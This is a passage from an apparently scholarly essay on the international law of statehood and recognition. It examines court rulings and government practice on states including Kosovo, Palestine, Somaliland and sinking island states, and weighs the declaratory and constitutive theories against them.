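The Court also had to decide when the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia became bound by the convention. In 1996 it used 27 April 1992, the day the Federal Republic adopted its constitution. Vidmar infers that the Court accepted this as the date the Federal Republic became a state, although the judges did not say so. In a separate case brought by Croatia, the Court confirmed in 2015 that the convention had not bound the Federal Republic before that day. Few governments had recognized the Federal Republic as a new state in April 1992, and it denied being one. But the Court did not need a theory of recognition, because it relied on the Federal Republic's own declaration that it would honour the old federation's treaties.

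### What the Kosovo opinion left open

Kosovo's representatives declared independence from Serbia on 17 February 2008. At Serbia's request, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether this was "in accordance with international law". In 2010 the judges answered, by ten votes to four, that the declaration did not violate international law.

The judges held, first, that general international law contains no rule against declaring independence. The Security Council had condemned earlier declarations, such as those of Rhodesia and Northern Cyprus, but the judges attributed this to the unlawful use of force or other grave breaches of international law connected with them. The judges then found that the special legal regime under which the UN had administered Kosovo since 1999 did not prohibit the declaration either, because those who issued it had acted as representatives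 of Kosovo's people and not as the self-governing institutions that the UN had set up.

The judges declined to decide almost everything that a theorist of statehood would want to know. They pointed out that the question did not ask whether Kosovo had become a state or what legal effect recognition by other states had. They also declined to say whether international law gives an oppressed population a right to secede. (Judges of the International Criminal Court limited their ruling on Palestine in a similar way in 2021, by confining it to the purposes of the court's own statute.)

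The opinion therefore supports neither theory, because a group may lawfully declare a state and still fail to found one. Kosovo's supporters could correctly say afterwards that declaring independence had broken no rule, and Serbia could correctly say that the Court had not found Kosovo to be independent. The Court noted that an act may be consistent with international law without being the exercise of a right.

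### The Quebec reference

In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that Quebec's institutions could not secede unilaterally under Canadian law and had no right to do so under international law. The federal government had referred these questions to the court after a referendum on sovereignty failed by about one percentage point in 1995. The court said that international law might allow secession by a colony or a people under foreign domination, and perhaps by a people whose state denied it any meaningful say in government, but that the people of Quebec were in none of these positions. It also held that Canada would have a constitutional duty to negotiate if a clear majority in Quebec voted for secession on a clear question.

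The court also considered what would happen if Quebec seceded anyway. It said the "ultimate success" of such a secession "would be dependent on recognition by the international community", a remark Vidmar quotes in discussing whether recognition can be constitutive. The remark sounds constitutive on its own, but earlier in the judgment the court had said that recognition is not necessary for statehood, at least in theory, and that a new state's viability depends on it "as a practical matter".

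Together, the two passages seem to concern whether a breakaway Quebec could survive rather than when it would gain legal personality. Crawford makes a similar concession about Taiwan and Somaliland. The judges added that recognition would not justify the secession retroactively. None of this was needed to decide whether Quebec had a right to secede, so these are passing remarks in a national court's advisory opinion. They are useful evidence of what experienced judges expected to happen but carry little weight as authority for either theory.

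### How recognition decides cases at home

The legal effects of recognition are most visible in national courts. In 1919 Soviet officials took the stock of a woodworking factory in north-western Russia under a nationalization decree. A Soviet trade delegation later sold some of the factory's boards to an English firm, James Sagor & Co. The A M Luther company, which had owned the factory, sued in London to recover them. In December 1920 the trial judge ruled for Luther, holding that the decree could not have transferred ownership because Britain had not recognized the Soviet government.

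In April 1921, after Britain had signed a trade agreement with Moscow, the Foreign Office wrote that it recognized the Soviet government as the de facto government of Russia. The following month the Court of Appeal reversed the judgment. It treated the recognition as effective from the Bolsheviks' seizure of power in 1917, so the decree had been valid when officials took the boards, and Sagor kept them. Crawford notes that recognition as a de facto government gave the Soviet authorities the same legal rights in court as full recognition would have.

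The facts in Russia were the same at trial and on appeal, and only the Foreign Office's position had changed, so for a litigant in London recognition was constitutive. Similarly, after Italy conquered Ethiopia, Emperor Haile Selassie sued in England for money owed to Ethiopia. He won at first because Britain still recognized him as the lawful sovereign, but he lost on appeal because Britain had by then recognized the Italian king instead.

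English judges ask the Foreign Office whom it recognizes and treat the reply as conclusive, because foreign policy belongs to the executive. They explained why in 1939, in a case about a Spanish ship called the *Arantzazu Mendi*: "Our State cannot speak with two voices on such a matter." The rule still applied in 2021, when the UK Supreme Court held that English courts had to accept Juan Guaidó as Venezuela's interim president because the British government had recognized him, even though Nicolás Maduro was actually governing the country. The ruling affected who could give orders about nearly two billion dollars' worth of Venezuelan gold held at the Bank of England.

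The rule determines which officials within the British constitution answer a question for English judges, whether or not their answer is right under international law. Britain's refusal to recognize Tinoco would have mattered a great deal in an English court in 1919, but Taft's award allowed Britain to rely on his acts in an international arbitration.

Crawford's warning against citing such cases for the constitutive theory is therefore sound for legal personality in general, but the cases may still be relevant to particular rights. If courts in many countries deny immunity to unrecognized states, and other governments accept this as lawful, there is some reason to doubt that customary law gives such states immunity. It would not follow that they lack other rights, such as the right not to be invaded. The cases therefore weaken the claim that a state has all its rights before it is recognized,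 but they cannot support the theory that it has none until then.

### Unrecognized but not ignored

A strict version of the English rule would have led to absurd results where a government went unrecognized for decades. The Carl Zeiss foundation in Jena, East Germany, sued in England to stop West German rivals and their distributors from using the Zeiss name. The defendants replied that the foundation had no authority to sue, because the council that now managed it had been created by a law of the German Democratic Republic, which Britain did not recognize. The Court of Appeal accepted this argument. If East German law had no legal effect in England, it was hard to see how anyone could marry, form a company or inherit property under it.

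The House of Lords avoided this result in 1966 by treating East Germany's government as a subordinate body of the Soviet Union. Britain recognized the Soviet Union as entitled to govern the territory, so the East German law was valid as an act the Soviet Union had authorized. Crawford calls this device virtually a legal fiction. By 1966 East Germany had had its own government for 17 years, and the Soviet Union treated it as a sovereign state.

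The judges fully accepted the Foreign Office's position but found a way to avoid its consequences, and their holding does not bear on whether East Germany was a state. English judges took the same approach in 1986 to Ciskei, a nominally independent "homeland" inside South Africa. In both cases, the facts on the ground had legal effects that the policy of non-recognition would otherwise have prevented.

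Later judges relied less on legal workarounds because they accepted that private rights can arise under unrecognized authorities. In a case about hotels in northern Cyprus, Lord Denning argued that English courts could take account of laws governing people's daily lives, "such as their marriages, their divorces, their leases". In 2001, an English judge accepted a divorce granted in Northern Cyprus. But a court upheld the government's refusal to let a Turkish airline fly there directly from Britain, because aviation is public and international in character.

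American judges had made a similar distinction since the Civil War, when they upheld ordinary private acts done under Confederate rule. In a 1933 case about confiscated Russian oil, a New York court observed that refusing to see Soviet Russia as a government regulating its own internal affairs would "give to fictions an air of reality". Crawford describes a Hungarian court that, by contrast, refused to accept a marriage concluded under early Soviet law. Since then, courts have generally moved towards protecting inhabitants from the consequences of their government's isolation. This protection gives legal effect to their private arrangements but does not give the unrecognized state any rights.

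### Kadic v Karadžić

Victims of atrocities in Bosnia sued the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić in New York in 1993, under a US statute that lets foreigners sue for violations of international law. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the Bosnian Serb republic, Srpska, was not a recognized state, so its leader could not have acted for a state. In 1995 a federal appeals court reinstated the claims.

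The appeal judges held that genocide and war crimes violate international law whoever commits them, so these claims did not depend on Srpska's status. But outside genocide and war, the law prohibited torture and summary execution only when someone acted with official authority. The judges applied the usual criteria for statehood and found that the victims' allegations, if true, met them. The victims alleged that Srpska controlled territory and a population, and had a president, a legislature, its own currency and agreements with other governments. The judges reasoned that Srpska did not need to be recognized as a state, because the ban on official torture applies to recognized and unrecognized states alike.

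This was a holding on the torture claims, although the judges also gave an alternative reason, that Karadžić might have acted together with Yugoslavia. It is among the clearest judicial uses of the declaratory theory, but it is narrow. The judges were deciding only whether the case could proceed, so they took the allegations as true. They considered Srpska a possible state for the purpose of holding its leader responsible, not of giving it rights, and two months later the Dayton agreement confirmed that it was part of Bosnia. Like governments that bring claims against entities they refuse to recognize, courts seem readier to accept an unrecognized entity's duties than its rights.

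Kilibarda considers the case law too ambiguous and context-dependent to prove a general rule about recognition. That seems slightly too sceptical about the international rulings, since arbitrators and judges who reached the question usually gave a declaratory answer. None of the international rulings discussed here holds that an effective community lacked legal personality because others had not recognized it. But the declaratory theory decided the result in only a few cases, and the International Court of Justice carefully avoided relying on it in Bosnia's 1996 case, the most direct opportunity to do so.

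### When a state loses its territory

The rulings so far concern how states and governments begin. Sea-level rise raises the question of how states end, because the land of countries such as Tuvalu and Kiribati, whose statehood is undisputed today, may become uninhabitable or disappear. If a state exists because it meets the criteria for statehood, it might be expected to end when it permanently stops meeting them. The Institut de Droit international implied this in 1936, when it said that recognition lapses if an essential element of the state permanently disappears.

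The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. The question did not directly address statehood, but 33 states and seven international organizations raised it in the proceedings, according to Columbia Law School's *Statehood in the Climate Crisis* (2025). Several asked for a strong presumption that a state continues to exist even if it loses all its territory and its population has to leave.

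The International Court of Justice's opinion of 23 July 2025, which appears in full in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), addresses the loss of statehood in one sentence of paragraph 363. The judges wrote that if an established state loses one of the elements that make it up, this "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". They gave no reasons. They discussed maritime zones, the areas of sea in which a coastal state has special rights, much more fully, examining the relevant treaty articles and citing the views of many states before concluding that states need not redraw their charts when coasts recede.

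Columbia Law School finds two possible readings of the sentence. On the narrow reading, the judges only restated a principle lawyers already accepted, that a state survives occupation, as Kuwait did, or the collapse of its government, as Somalia did. On the broad reading, they extended this principle to a state that has sunk beneath the sea. The context favours the broad reading, because the sentence comes directly after the islands' arguments. But the sentence itself does not mention sea-level rise, and it refers to the loss of "one" element. A submerged country would probably lose its resident population as well as its territory, which would leave its government with little to govern.

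Four judges addressed the issue separately. Vice-President Sebutinde and Judge Aurescu thought the Court should have affirmed continued statehood more firmly. Aurescu would have added that the loss of an element of statehood cannot affect UN membership, and would have based the presumption on the need for legal stability and certainty. He also argued that continued recognition could be a form of restitution, the duty to restore what a wrongful act has destroyed, and Judge Bhandari alluded to the same idea. On that view, states whose unlawful emissions helped to submerge a country would have to keep recognizing it. This duty would have a very different basis from Lauterpacht's duty to recognize, and would bind only the states responsible.

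Judge Tomka disagreed. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts*, he considered statehood "heavily tied to territory" and thought that losing all of it would tend to end the state as a subject of international law. He accepted that a growing number of states took the opposite view, but did not think they had yet established a new rule of custom. He observed that past cases of continuity involved temporary losses, such as the collapse of a government. This is the strongest objection to the broad reading. Kuwait's government, for example, was in exile for only seven months and still had territory to which it could return.

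### From the Court to the General Assembly

In May 2026 the UN General Assembly went further than the Court in resolution 80/263, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2026), which it adopted by 141 votes to 8 with 28 abstentions. In paragraph 7, the Assembly recalls the Court's sentence and then "affirms the continuity of statehood in the face of sea level rise" without the Court's qualification, "not necessarily".

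Green (2026), in *The Power of ‘Constructive Misreading’*, argues that the Assembly went far beyond what the judges concluded. The two texts support this, since the judges said that a state might survive the loss of an element, while the Assembly said that states do survive this particular threat. The British government voted for the resolution but said it was meant to "reflect, not develop or interpret" the opinion. That statement cannot change the wording of paragraph 7, but it weakens the vote as evidence of custom, because Britain denied that it was accepting anything new.

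The size of the majority is also an imperfect measure of governments' views on island states, because they voted on the whole resolution, most of which concerns emissions, compliance and reparation. Some may have voted in favour to support climate action in general, and others may have voted against for reasons unrelated to island states. Jean-Baptiste Dudant, who assisted the International Law Commission's work on the subject, argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Concluding the Normative Synergy on State Continuity* that states broadly support the survival of the islands but have not agreed on the legal means of securing it.

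A second text, the UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise, deals with sea-level rise alone. Governments approved it by consensus on 24 September 2026, and the Assembly endorsed it without a vote on 12 October. Aitken (2026), in *The Landmark UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise*, sees it as an international consensus that submerged states keep both their statehood and their UN membership. Matthias Nouvet, in *The UN Declaration on Sea Level Rise* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), is more cautious. He reads the paragraph on statehood as confirming the Court's position that losing one element does not necessarily end a state, but notes that the paragraph gives no legal ground for this. The declaration has wider support than the May resolution but, on Nouvet's reading, commits governments to less.

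If governments come to accept continued statehood as law, the declaratory theory will need a further amendment so that its criteria govern how a community becomes a state but not how long it remains one. Similarly, in domestic law, a company may need founders and capital to register but does not cease to exist when it runs out of money.

A constitutive writer could claim a submerged state as the perfect example of the theory, since its existence would depend on little except acceptance by other governments. Australia has already promised Tuvalu such acceptance in a treaty that recognizes its permanent continuity. Whether this explanation is right depends on what a government that refused acceptance would owe Tuvalu. It would still have to respect Tuvalu's rights if a general rule of continuity existed, but not if Tuvalu's statehood depended only on each government's acceptance.

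The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS, 2024) has proposed a third possibility, declaring that its members' statehood and UN membership will cease only if their populations freely choose another status. Statehood would then depend on the choice of the people concerned rather than on factual criteria or foreign governments. In practice, UN membership may protect these states sooner than any agreement on theory. The Charter provides for expelling a member that persistently violates its principles, but it has no procedure for removing one that has lost its land.

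## Recognition granted early, withheld or withdrawn

Courts decide few claims to statehood, so most of the evidence about recognition comes from what governments do. Their decisions to recognize a state depend only loosely on whether it controls its territory. In September 2025 Britain recognized Palestine, whose government had been unable to govern Gaza since 2007. No UN member recognized Somaliland, which has run its own affairs since 1991, until the last week of 2025.

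### The rule against recognizing too early

Applying the rule against premature recognition means deciding how early is too early, as the United States had to do when Spain's American colonies revolted. In March 1822 President Monroe asked Congress to support recognition of the new republics, and the Spanish minister in Washington protested. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams replied that his government was only acknowledging existing facts and that Spain remained free to try to recover the provinces.

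Adams explained the test in his May 1823 instructions to the first American minister to Colombia. He wrote that while Spain fought on with a rational or even a remote prospect of success, the United States could not have recognized the colonies without failing in its duties to Spain. Recognition would have treated the question the war was about as already settled.

The United States applied this test a little more loosely than Adams stated it. When it recognized Colombia in June 1822, Spanish troops still held Puerto Cabello, on the coast of present-day Venezuela, and did not surrender it until November 1823. It was stricter about Peru, where Spain had a large army until December 1824, and did not recognize it until 1826. Self-interest had contributed to earlier delay, since the United States was reluctant to offend Spain before the treaty ceding Florida took effect in 1821.

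Adams's test fits the declaratory theory well, because he treated independence as a fact that a foreign government could get wrong. The test depends more on the parent state's chances of regaining control than on how well the new government runs, so a chaotic colony may pass if the colonial power has left, and a well-run province may fail if the parent state's army is advancing.

Governments have sometimes ignored the test. In November 1903 the United States recognized Panama three days after it declared independence from Colombia, while American warships kept Colombian troops from putting down the revolt. The United States later paid Colombia $25 million under a treaty signed in 1914. The payment looks like compensation for a wrong, although the US Senate removed an expression of regret from the treaty before approving it. By the time Colombia received the money, Panama had governed itself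 for almost two decades. Recognizing a community too early can therefore wrong the parent state even if the community later becomes a state.

Biafra declared independence from Nigeria in May 1967. Four African governments recognized it in 1968 and Haiti followed in 1969, but Biafra's forces surrendered in January 1970, ending the secession. Julius Nyerere, the president of Tanzania, had argued that Nigeria had lost its claim to the loyalty of people it had failed to protect from massacre, not that Biafra was winning.

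A declaratory lawyer would say that the five governments recognized a community that had not yet become a state. On the extreme constitutive theory, until Biafra collapsed it was a legal person only for those five governments. This view is consistent, but the five recognitions did not oblige Nigeria or its arms suppliers to leave Biafra alone.

### States that began without control of their territory

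The Congo's admission to the UN shows that other states would accept a former colony as a state even when its government had little control. The country became independent on 30 June 1960. Its army began to mutiny on 5 July, and on 7 July the Security Council recommended it for membership. By the time the General Assembly admitted it on 20 September, its president and prime minister had each dismissed the other, the army's chief of staff had suspended both, and Katanga had declared its secession. Rival delegations claimed the Congolese seat, and the Assembly did not choose between them until November, after it had already accepted the Congo as a state.

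A constitutive writer can say that other governments gave the Congo a status that its own government could not have earned. Crawford's declaratory explanation, that a new state needs less control over its territory when nobody else has a claim to it, fits the events equally well. The events would favor one explanation over the other only if some government had refused to recognize the Congo and claimed to owe it nothing for that reason, and no government seems to have done so.

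Guinea-Bissau is a harder case for the declaratory theory because Portugal, the colonial power, had not agreed to leave. The PAIGC, the movement fighting Portuguese rule, declared independence on 24 September 1973 in countryside it held. Portugal still held the capital and the other main towns, and had tens of thousands of troops in the country. Dozens of governments recognized the new state within weeks. On 2 November the General Assembly voted 93 to 7, with 30 abstentions, to welcome its independence and to condemn Portugal for illegally occupying parts of its territory. Portugal recognized Guinea-Bissau only in September 1974, after a coup in Lisbon that April.

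By Adams's test, the governments that recognized Guinea-Bissau in 1973 wronged Portugal, which had more than a remote prospect of keeping the colony. They had to rely on a different rule, self-determination. If a colony's territory is legally separate from that of the state administering it, as the UN General Assembly had declared in 1970, Portugal was not losing any territory of its own. A declaratory writer can then say that the right to independence made up for the PAIGC's incomplete control.

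On the constitutive view, the recognitions themselves created the state, so Guinea-Bissau was not yet a state for Britain and the United States, which both voted against the resolution. But Western critics objected mainly that the PAIGC did not control the country. They were disputing whether Guinea-Bissau met the criteria for statehood, and they would not have needed to do so if their refusal to recognize it had settled the matter.

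### The European conditions of 1991

Self-determination for colonies could not justify the early recognition of Croatia and Bosnia, which were republics inside a European federation. The European Community's members tried to agree on a common policy in guidelines adopted on 16 December 1991. They asked each new state in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union to:

- respect the UN Charter and European commitments on the rule of law, democracy and human rights
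- guarantee the rights of ethnic and national groups and minorities
- accept that frontiers could change only peacefully and by agreement
- take over existing commitments on disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation
- settle questions of state succession and regional disputes by agreement, including by arbitration where appropriate.

The members also promised not to recognize entities that resulted from aggression. They kept some discretion by referring to "the political realities in each case".

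The common policy lasted about a week. The Yugoslav republics had until 23 December to apply, and on that day Germany announced that it would recognize Croatia and Slovenia without waiting for the arbitration commission's advice. The other European Community members followed on 15 January 1992. Serb forces then held between a quarter and a third of Croatia, and the Croatian government did not recover most of this land until 1995. The Community recognized Bosnia on 6 April 1992, as the siege of Sarajevo was beginning. Within months Bosnian Serb forces held well over half the country.

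Declaratory lawyers can either say that Croatia and Bosnia were recognized prematurely or follow the Badinter commission in holding that Yugoslavia was dissolving, so no parent state remained whose rights recognition could violate. The second answer makes Croatia and Bosnia similar to the Congo, but it requires rejecting Belgrade's claim that the old federation continued.

Under the constitutive theory, recognition gave Bosnia a legal status that it could not have won on the battlefield. Some supporters of early recognition hoped for this effect, because an attack from Serbia on a recognized state would plainly be an international war. Recognition did not prevent the war. It may have helped Bosnia survive as one country in the 1995 peace agreement, though foreign troops and air strikes probably did more.

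The guidelines support neither theory strongly, because they listed the terms on which the Community's members would grant recognition but did not define when a state begins to exist. A declaratory lawyer can therefore treat promises about minorities as a condition of diplomatic relations, and a constitutive lawyer as a condition of legal personality.

### Palestine: wide recognition and little control

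The Palestine Liberation Organization declared a state in Algiers in November 1988, when it controlled none of the territory it claimed. Many governments recognized the state anyway, and by the summer of 2025, 147 of the UN's 193 members had done so. According to Al-Monitor's *Palestinian state more distant than ever, a year after recognition* (2026), ten more countries followed that September, including France, Britain, Canada and Australia. EJIL: Talk!'s *Recognition of Palestine, the International Law of Statelessness, and International Refugee Law* (2026) puts the total at 157 members, or about 80 percent, as of November 2026. The United States is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has not recognized Palestine, and it vetoed full UN membership in 2024.

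The new recognitions did not give the Palestinian Authority any more control. Al-Monitor reports that a year later, Israeli settler violence had worsened, the Authority was weaker, and approvals for new settlements had reached an unprecedented number. A Palestinian deputy foreign minister said that recognition had made a two-state solution a political and diplomatic reality, but that conditions on the ground still depended on Israel.

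EJIL: Talk! finds that even states that recognize Palestine differ sharply over whether Palestinians abroad are still stateless. The better view is that Palestinians with no other nationality are stateless, because a person is stateless unless some state considers them its national under its own law, and Palestine has no nationality law.

In the International Criminal Court's *Decision on the ‘Prosecution request pursuant to article 19(3) for a ruling’* (2021), a majority of the judges held that Palestine was a party to the court's statute, so the court had jurisdiction over crimes committed in Gaza and the West Bank, including East Jerusalem. They relied on Palestine's accession to the statute, which the UN Secretary-General had accepted in 2015, after the General Assembly made Palestine a non-member observer state in 2012. The judges did not think it was for them to reopen that accession,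 and they left Palestine's status under general international law undecided.

Denys Keshkentii and Nir Plesser object that the court never examined Palestine's statehood on the merits, and that the Palestinian applicant exercised no governmental authority in Gaza in January 2015 (summarized in Legal Theory Blog, *Keshkentii & Plesser on the Palestine Situation at the ICC*, 2026). Both points weaken the ruling as evidence that Palestine meets the criteria, but the judges had not claimed to decide whether it does. The ruling also did not finally settle the court's jurisdiction. In April 2025 the Appeals Chamber found that judges had been wrong to dismiss as premature Israel's argument from the Oslo Accords, the agreements it made with the PLO in the 1990s.

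Kilibarda's theory explains the ruling better than the declaratory and constitutive theories do, because a treaty made Palestine's status binding for the purposes of that treaty, whether or not the other parties had recognized Palestine.

### The British dispute of 2025

In July 2025 Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, announced that Britain would recognize Palestine in September unless Israel agreed to a ceasefire, committed to a lasting peace and took other steps. The next day, 40 parliamentarians and lawyers wrote to the attorney general that recognition would be "contrary to international law". They argued that Palestine had neither a defined territory nor a single functioning government.

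Just Security's *Reactions to the British Debate About the Legality of Recognizing Palestinian Statehood* (2025) examines the letter and a longer opinion by Malcolm Shaw, an international lawyer who was also representing Israel at the International Court of Justice. Shaw accepted that the Palestinians have a right to self-determination, but denied that this right had already produced a state. He argued that recognition cannot replace the facts required for statehood, which include a government with full and effective control over a meaningful area. He concluded that British recognition would be premature and inconsistent with international law.

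Guglielmo Verdirame, a law professor and member of the House of Lords who signed the letter, made a similar case in UnHerd (2025). He cited the Badinter commission's view that the existence of a state is a question of fact. He pointed out that the British government wanted Hamas gone and the Palestinian Authority reformed, but had not identified any single authority as Palestine's effective government. He also asked why Britain relied on self-determination for the Palestinians when it had just backed Morocco's plan for Western Sahara, whose people have the same right.

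Marko Milanovic, another international lawyer, replied that recognition would be lawful. According to Prospect, he observed that the letter did not mention self-determination and that Israel's unlawful occupation was itself keeping Palestine from meeting the requirement of effective government.

Milanovic drew here on a passage in Crawford's earlier book. Crawford suggested that if one party's wrongdoing prevented something that ought to have been done, international law might one day treat it as done. He did not think the law had reached that point for Palestine in 2006. Just Security doubts that the exception clearly applies now, because Israel is not solely responsible for the Palestinian government's lack of control. Hamas took Gaza by force in 2007, and a Palestinian unity government formed in 2014 dissolved a year later, when President Abbas acknowledged that it could not operate in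 Gaza.

In *Malcolm Shaw's recent Opinion on Palestine's statehood and recognition*, Orakhelashvili went further than Milanovic and denied that the Montevideo Convention requires effective control, since it mentions only "government". He argued that the question was who validly represents a people entitled to independence, and which territory the law assigns to them.

Orakhelashvili is right about the wording of the convention, but this reading would leave little of the government criterion. A government that governs nowhere is hard to distinguish from a political movement with a good legal claim. The Palestinian Authority is not in that position, because it administers parts of the West Bank. On the facts, Shaw and Verdirame have the stronger argument about government, and the letter was probably right on this point according to Just Security too. Shaw and Verdirame's argument about territory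 is weaker, because Shaw himself accepts that a state does not need settled borders.

But their conclusion about recognition does not follow. Premature recognition is a wrong against the parent state, and Orakhelashvili points out that Palestine has never legally been part of another state. He therefore rejects Shaw's comparison with Biafra, which lay inside Nigeria. He also rejects the comparison with Northern Cyprus, where the objection to recognition is the unlawful use of force and would apply however long the government had been in control. Israel could claim to be the wronged party only if it had title to the land, and the International Court of Justice found in 2024 that its presence in the occupied territory is unlawful. If Palestine did not meet the criteria, Britain may have been wrong to recognize it, but it is hard to say whose rights Britain violated.

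Verdirame's point about Western Sahara shows that British policy was inconsistent, but not which of the two decisions was wrong. He and Prospect make a more serious criticism of Starmer's conditions. If recognition acknowledges a fact, Palestine's statehood could not depend on whether Israel agreed to a ceasefire. Orakhelashvili answers that a government free to grant or refuse recognition may set conditions, even ones that a third party must meet, but this defends the conditions only by treating recognition as a policy decision.

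Britain recognized Palestine on 21 September 2025. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK formally recognises Palestinian State* (2025) based the decision on the right to self-determination and the need to protect the prospect of two states, without discussing population, territory or effective government. In 1986, by contrast, a minister told Parliament that Bophuthatswana, one of South Africa's nominally independent homelands, would have to meet the "normal criteria" for recognition: a clearly defined territory with a population, a government in effective control, and independence in external relations. The minister added that other factors, including UN resolutions, might also matter. The 2025 decision fits that approach only if these other factors can outweigh most of the normal criteria.

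That also affects what 157 recognitions prove. EJIL: Talk! describes them as a strong consensus that Palestine meets the criteria for statehood, so far as the criteria are relevant, even if recognition does not itself create a state. This would be more convincing if the recognizing governments had said that Palestine meets the criteria. Britain's statement suggests that a government can recognize Palestine because it thinks the Palestinians ought to have a state. The recognitions are much better evidence that most governments are willing to treat Palestine as a state now. Crawford allowed that general recognition "may be practically conclusive", and Just Security expected that recognition by Britain, France and Canada would make an international tribunal very unlikely to rule against Palestinian statehood.

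### Somaliland: decades of control and one recognition

Somaliland declared independence in 1991, when Somalia's central government collapsed, and has since had its own currency, army, constitution and elections, but no UN member recognized it until Israel did on 26 December 2025. Israel said that Somaliland satisfied the "objective criteria for statehood" in customary international law, and Tekuya agrees in *Two Distinct Legal Regimes of State Recognition*. Somaliland has more than six million people, a government that controls most of the territory, and representative offices in several foreign capitals. Tekuya treats its disputed eastern border as an ordinary boundary problem, but the dispute is slightly more serious than that, because local forces drove Somaliland's army out of the eastern town of Las Anod in 2023. Even so, the government in Hargeisa controls a larger share of the land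 it claims than Bosnia's government did within months of its recognition in 1992.

Somalia objects that Israel's recognition of Somaliland violated Somalia's territorial integrity, and the African Union and 21 Arab, Islamic and African states also rejected the recognition. Somalia's objection is weak on Adams's test, because Somalia has not governed Somaliland for more than three decades and has shown no sign of being able to retake it. The objection is stronger if a parent state keeps its title to territory until it consents to a separation.

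Tekuya argues that members of the African Union may not recognize a breakaway region without its parent state's consent, because they have promised to respect the borders they had at independence. Ethiopia gave that consent for Eritrea, and Sudan gave it for South Sudan. Under this argument, the promise does not bind Israel. The African Union's condemnation of secession in Mali supports this reading, as do the condemnations by its predecessor, the Organization of African Unity, of secession in Biafra and the Comoros. But four African governments recognized Biafra, and Somaliland can claim to be restoring a colonial border, because it was a British protectorate and then independent for five days in 1960 before it joined the former Italian colony to form Somalia.

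No other UN member had followed Israel in recognizing Somaliland by mid-October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026). On 12 October, Donald Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" at a campaign rally in Ohio, and Somaliland's presidency thanked him for recognizing it. But recognition requires an intention to recognize, and allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) notes that the remark came in a passage about American politics and immigration. Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026) reports that six weeks later the United States reaffirmed that it regards Somaliland as part of Somalia.

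Under the declaratory theory, Somaliland has probably been a state for years, while Palestine's statehood is doubtful. Under the extreme constitutive theory, Palestine is a state for 157 UN members and Somaliland for one. Each theory has one result that many lawyers would find hard to accept. Declaratory writers can avoid that result by giving more weight to self-determination, which helps Palestine as an occupied territory but does little for Somaliland, because most governments regard its people as part of Somalia's people. The theory then fits what governments do, but effective control matters less than it does in the usual statement of the theory.

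### Whether a government can take recognition back

More than a hundred states have recognized Kosovo since it declared independence from Serbia in 2008. The International Court of Justice found that the declaration did not violate international law. Suriname recognized Kosovo in July 2016 but withdrew its recognition in October 2017, and Serbia then campaigned for other governments to withdraw theirs. By March 2020 Serbia counted 18 withdrawals, including those of Burundi, Ghana and Sierra Leone.

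The exact number is uncertain because Kosovo disputes some of Serbia's claims. In 2018, for example, Serbia announced that Liberia had withdrawn recognition, and Liberia then said that its relations with Kosovo continued. In an agreement made at the White House in September 2020, Serbia promised to suspend its campaign for a year, and Kosovo promised not to apply to international organizations during that year. The two promises show that the campaign was mainly meant to keep Kosovo out of these organizations. Kosovo had missed admission to UNESCO by three votes in 2015, so a few governments could decide such applications.

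Article 6 of the Montevideo Convention says that recognition is "unconditional and irrevocable". Neither Kosovo nor Suriname is a party to the convention, so Article 6 could bind them only as a rule of custom, and practice gives such a rule only mixed support. Dozens of governments have cancelled or frozen their recognition of the Sahrawi Arab Democratic Republic, the state that the independence movement in Western Sahara proclaimed in 1976. They include Ecuador, a party to the Montevideo Convention, which suspended its recognition in 2024. (Governments that drop Taiwan in favour of Beijing are a different case, because they are usually choosing which government represents China.)

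On the declaratory theory, withdrawing recognition cannot undo statehood, because recognition did not create it. If Kosovo met the criteria in 2016, it did not stop meeting them because Suriname changed its policy. A government may still change its view if it decides that it was mistaken about the facts, or if the facts change, as the Institut de Droit international allowed in its 1936 resolution. On this reading, "irrevocable" means that a government may not escape its duties to an existing state by withdrawing recognition.

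The constitutive theory has more trouble with withdrawal. If Suriname owed Kosovo the duties of one state to another only because it had consented, those duties would seem to end when it withdraws its consent. Oppenheim held that they survive. A constitutive writer can defend him by comparing recognition to a contract, which a party cannot normally cancel just by changing its mind. But many contracts allow either side to end them by giving notice, so the writer must also explain why recognition cannot be ended that way.

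Withdrawals are even more awkward for theories that require recognition by many states. If broad recognition made Kosovo a state after its contested secession, as Vidmar's argument would allow, enough withdrawals might seem to reverse the result, but nobody can say how many. There is also no sign that governments thought Kosovo was closer to losing its right not to be attacked when Serbia announced the eighteenth withdrawal. Serbia itself does not argue that withdrawals can end an existing state. It maintains that Kosovo has always been part of Serbia and cites the withdrawals as evidence that other governments now agree.

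Kenya, Sudan and Syria recognized Kosovo in 2025, after other states had withdrawn their recognition. Throughout these changes, the same government in Pristina controlled most of the territory, with NATO troops in the country, and Kosovo remained a member of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Its legal position is still disputed.

### What the conduct of governments can prove

Decisions about recognition offer plenty of practice as evidence of custom, but very little stated belief about the law. Israel gave an explicitly legal reason for recognizing Somaliland, but it also had an interest in a partner across the Gulf of Aden from Yemen, whose Houthi forces had attacked shipping. Cameron Hudson, a former White House adviser on Africa quoted by allAfrica, thought that Trump might recognize Somaliland simply to snub Somalia. Recognition for that reason would add to the number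 of recognitions but provide almost no evidence about the law.

Protests are usually better evidence than congratulatory telegrams, because the protesting state is asserting a right and the foreign government has some reason to answer in legal terms. Spain in 1822, Colombia in 1903 and Serbia in 2008 each complained that a foreign government had recognized part of its territory too early, and Adams answered Spain in legal terms. These protests support the rule against premature recognition, but they do not establish that recognition has no constitutive effect, because a parent state would also have good reason to protest if recognition did create a state on its territory.

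The arguments of governments and lawyers who oppose recognition are better evidence on that point. Opponents of recognizing Guinea-Bissau and Palestine argued that the governments there lacked control, Serbia argues that Kosovo's secession was unlawful, and Somalia appeals to its territorial integrity. None of these arguments depends on the speaker's own refusal to recognize. If governments believed the extreme constitutive theory, they could say that an entity had no rights against them because they had not recognized it, without arguing about the facts.

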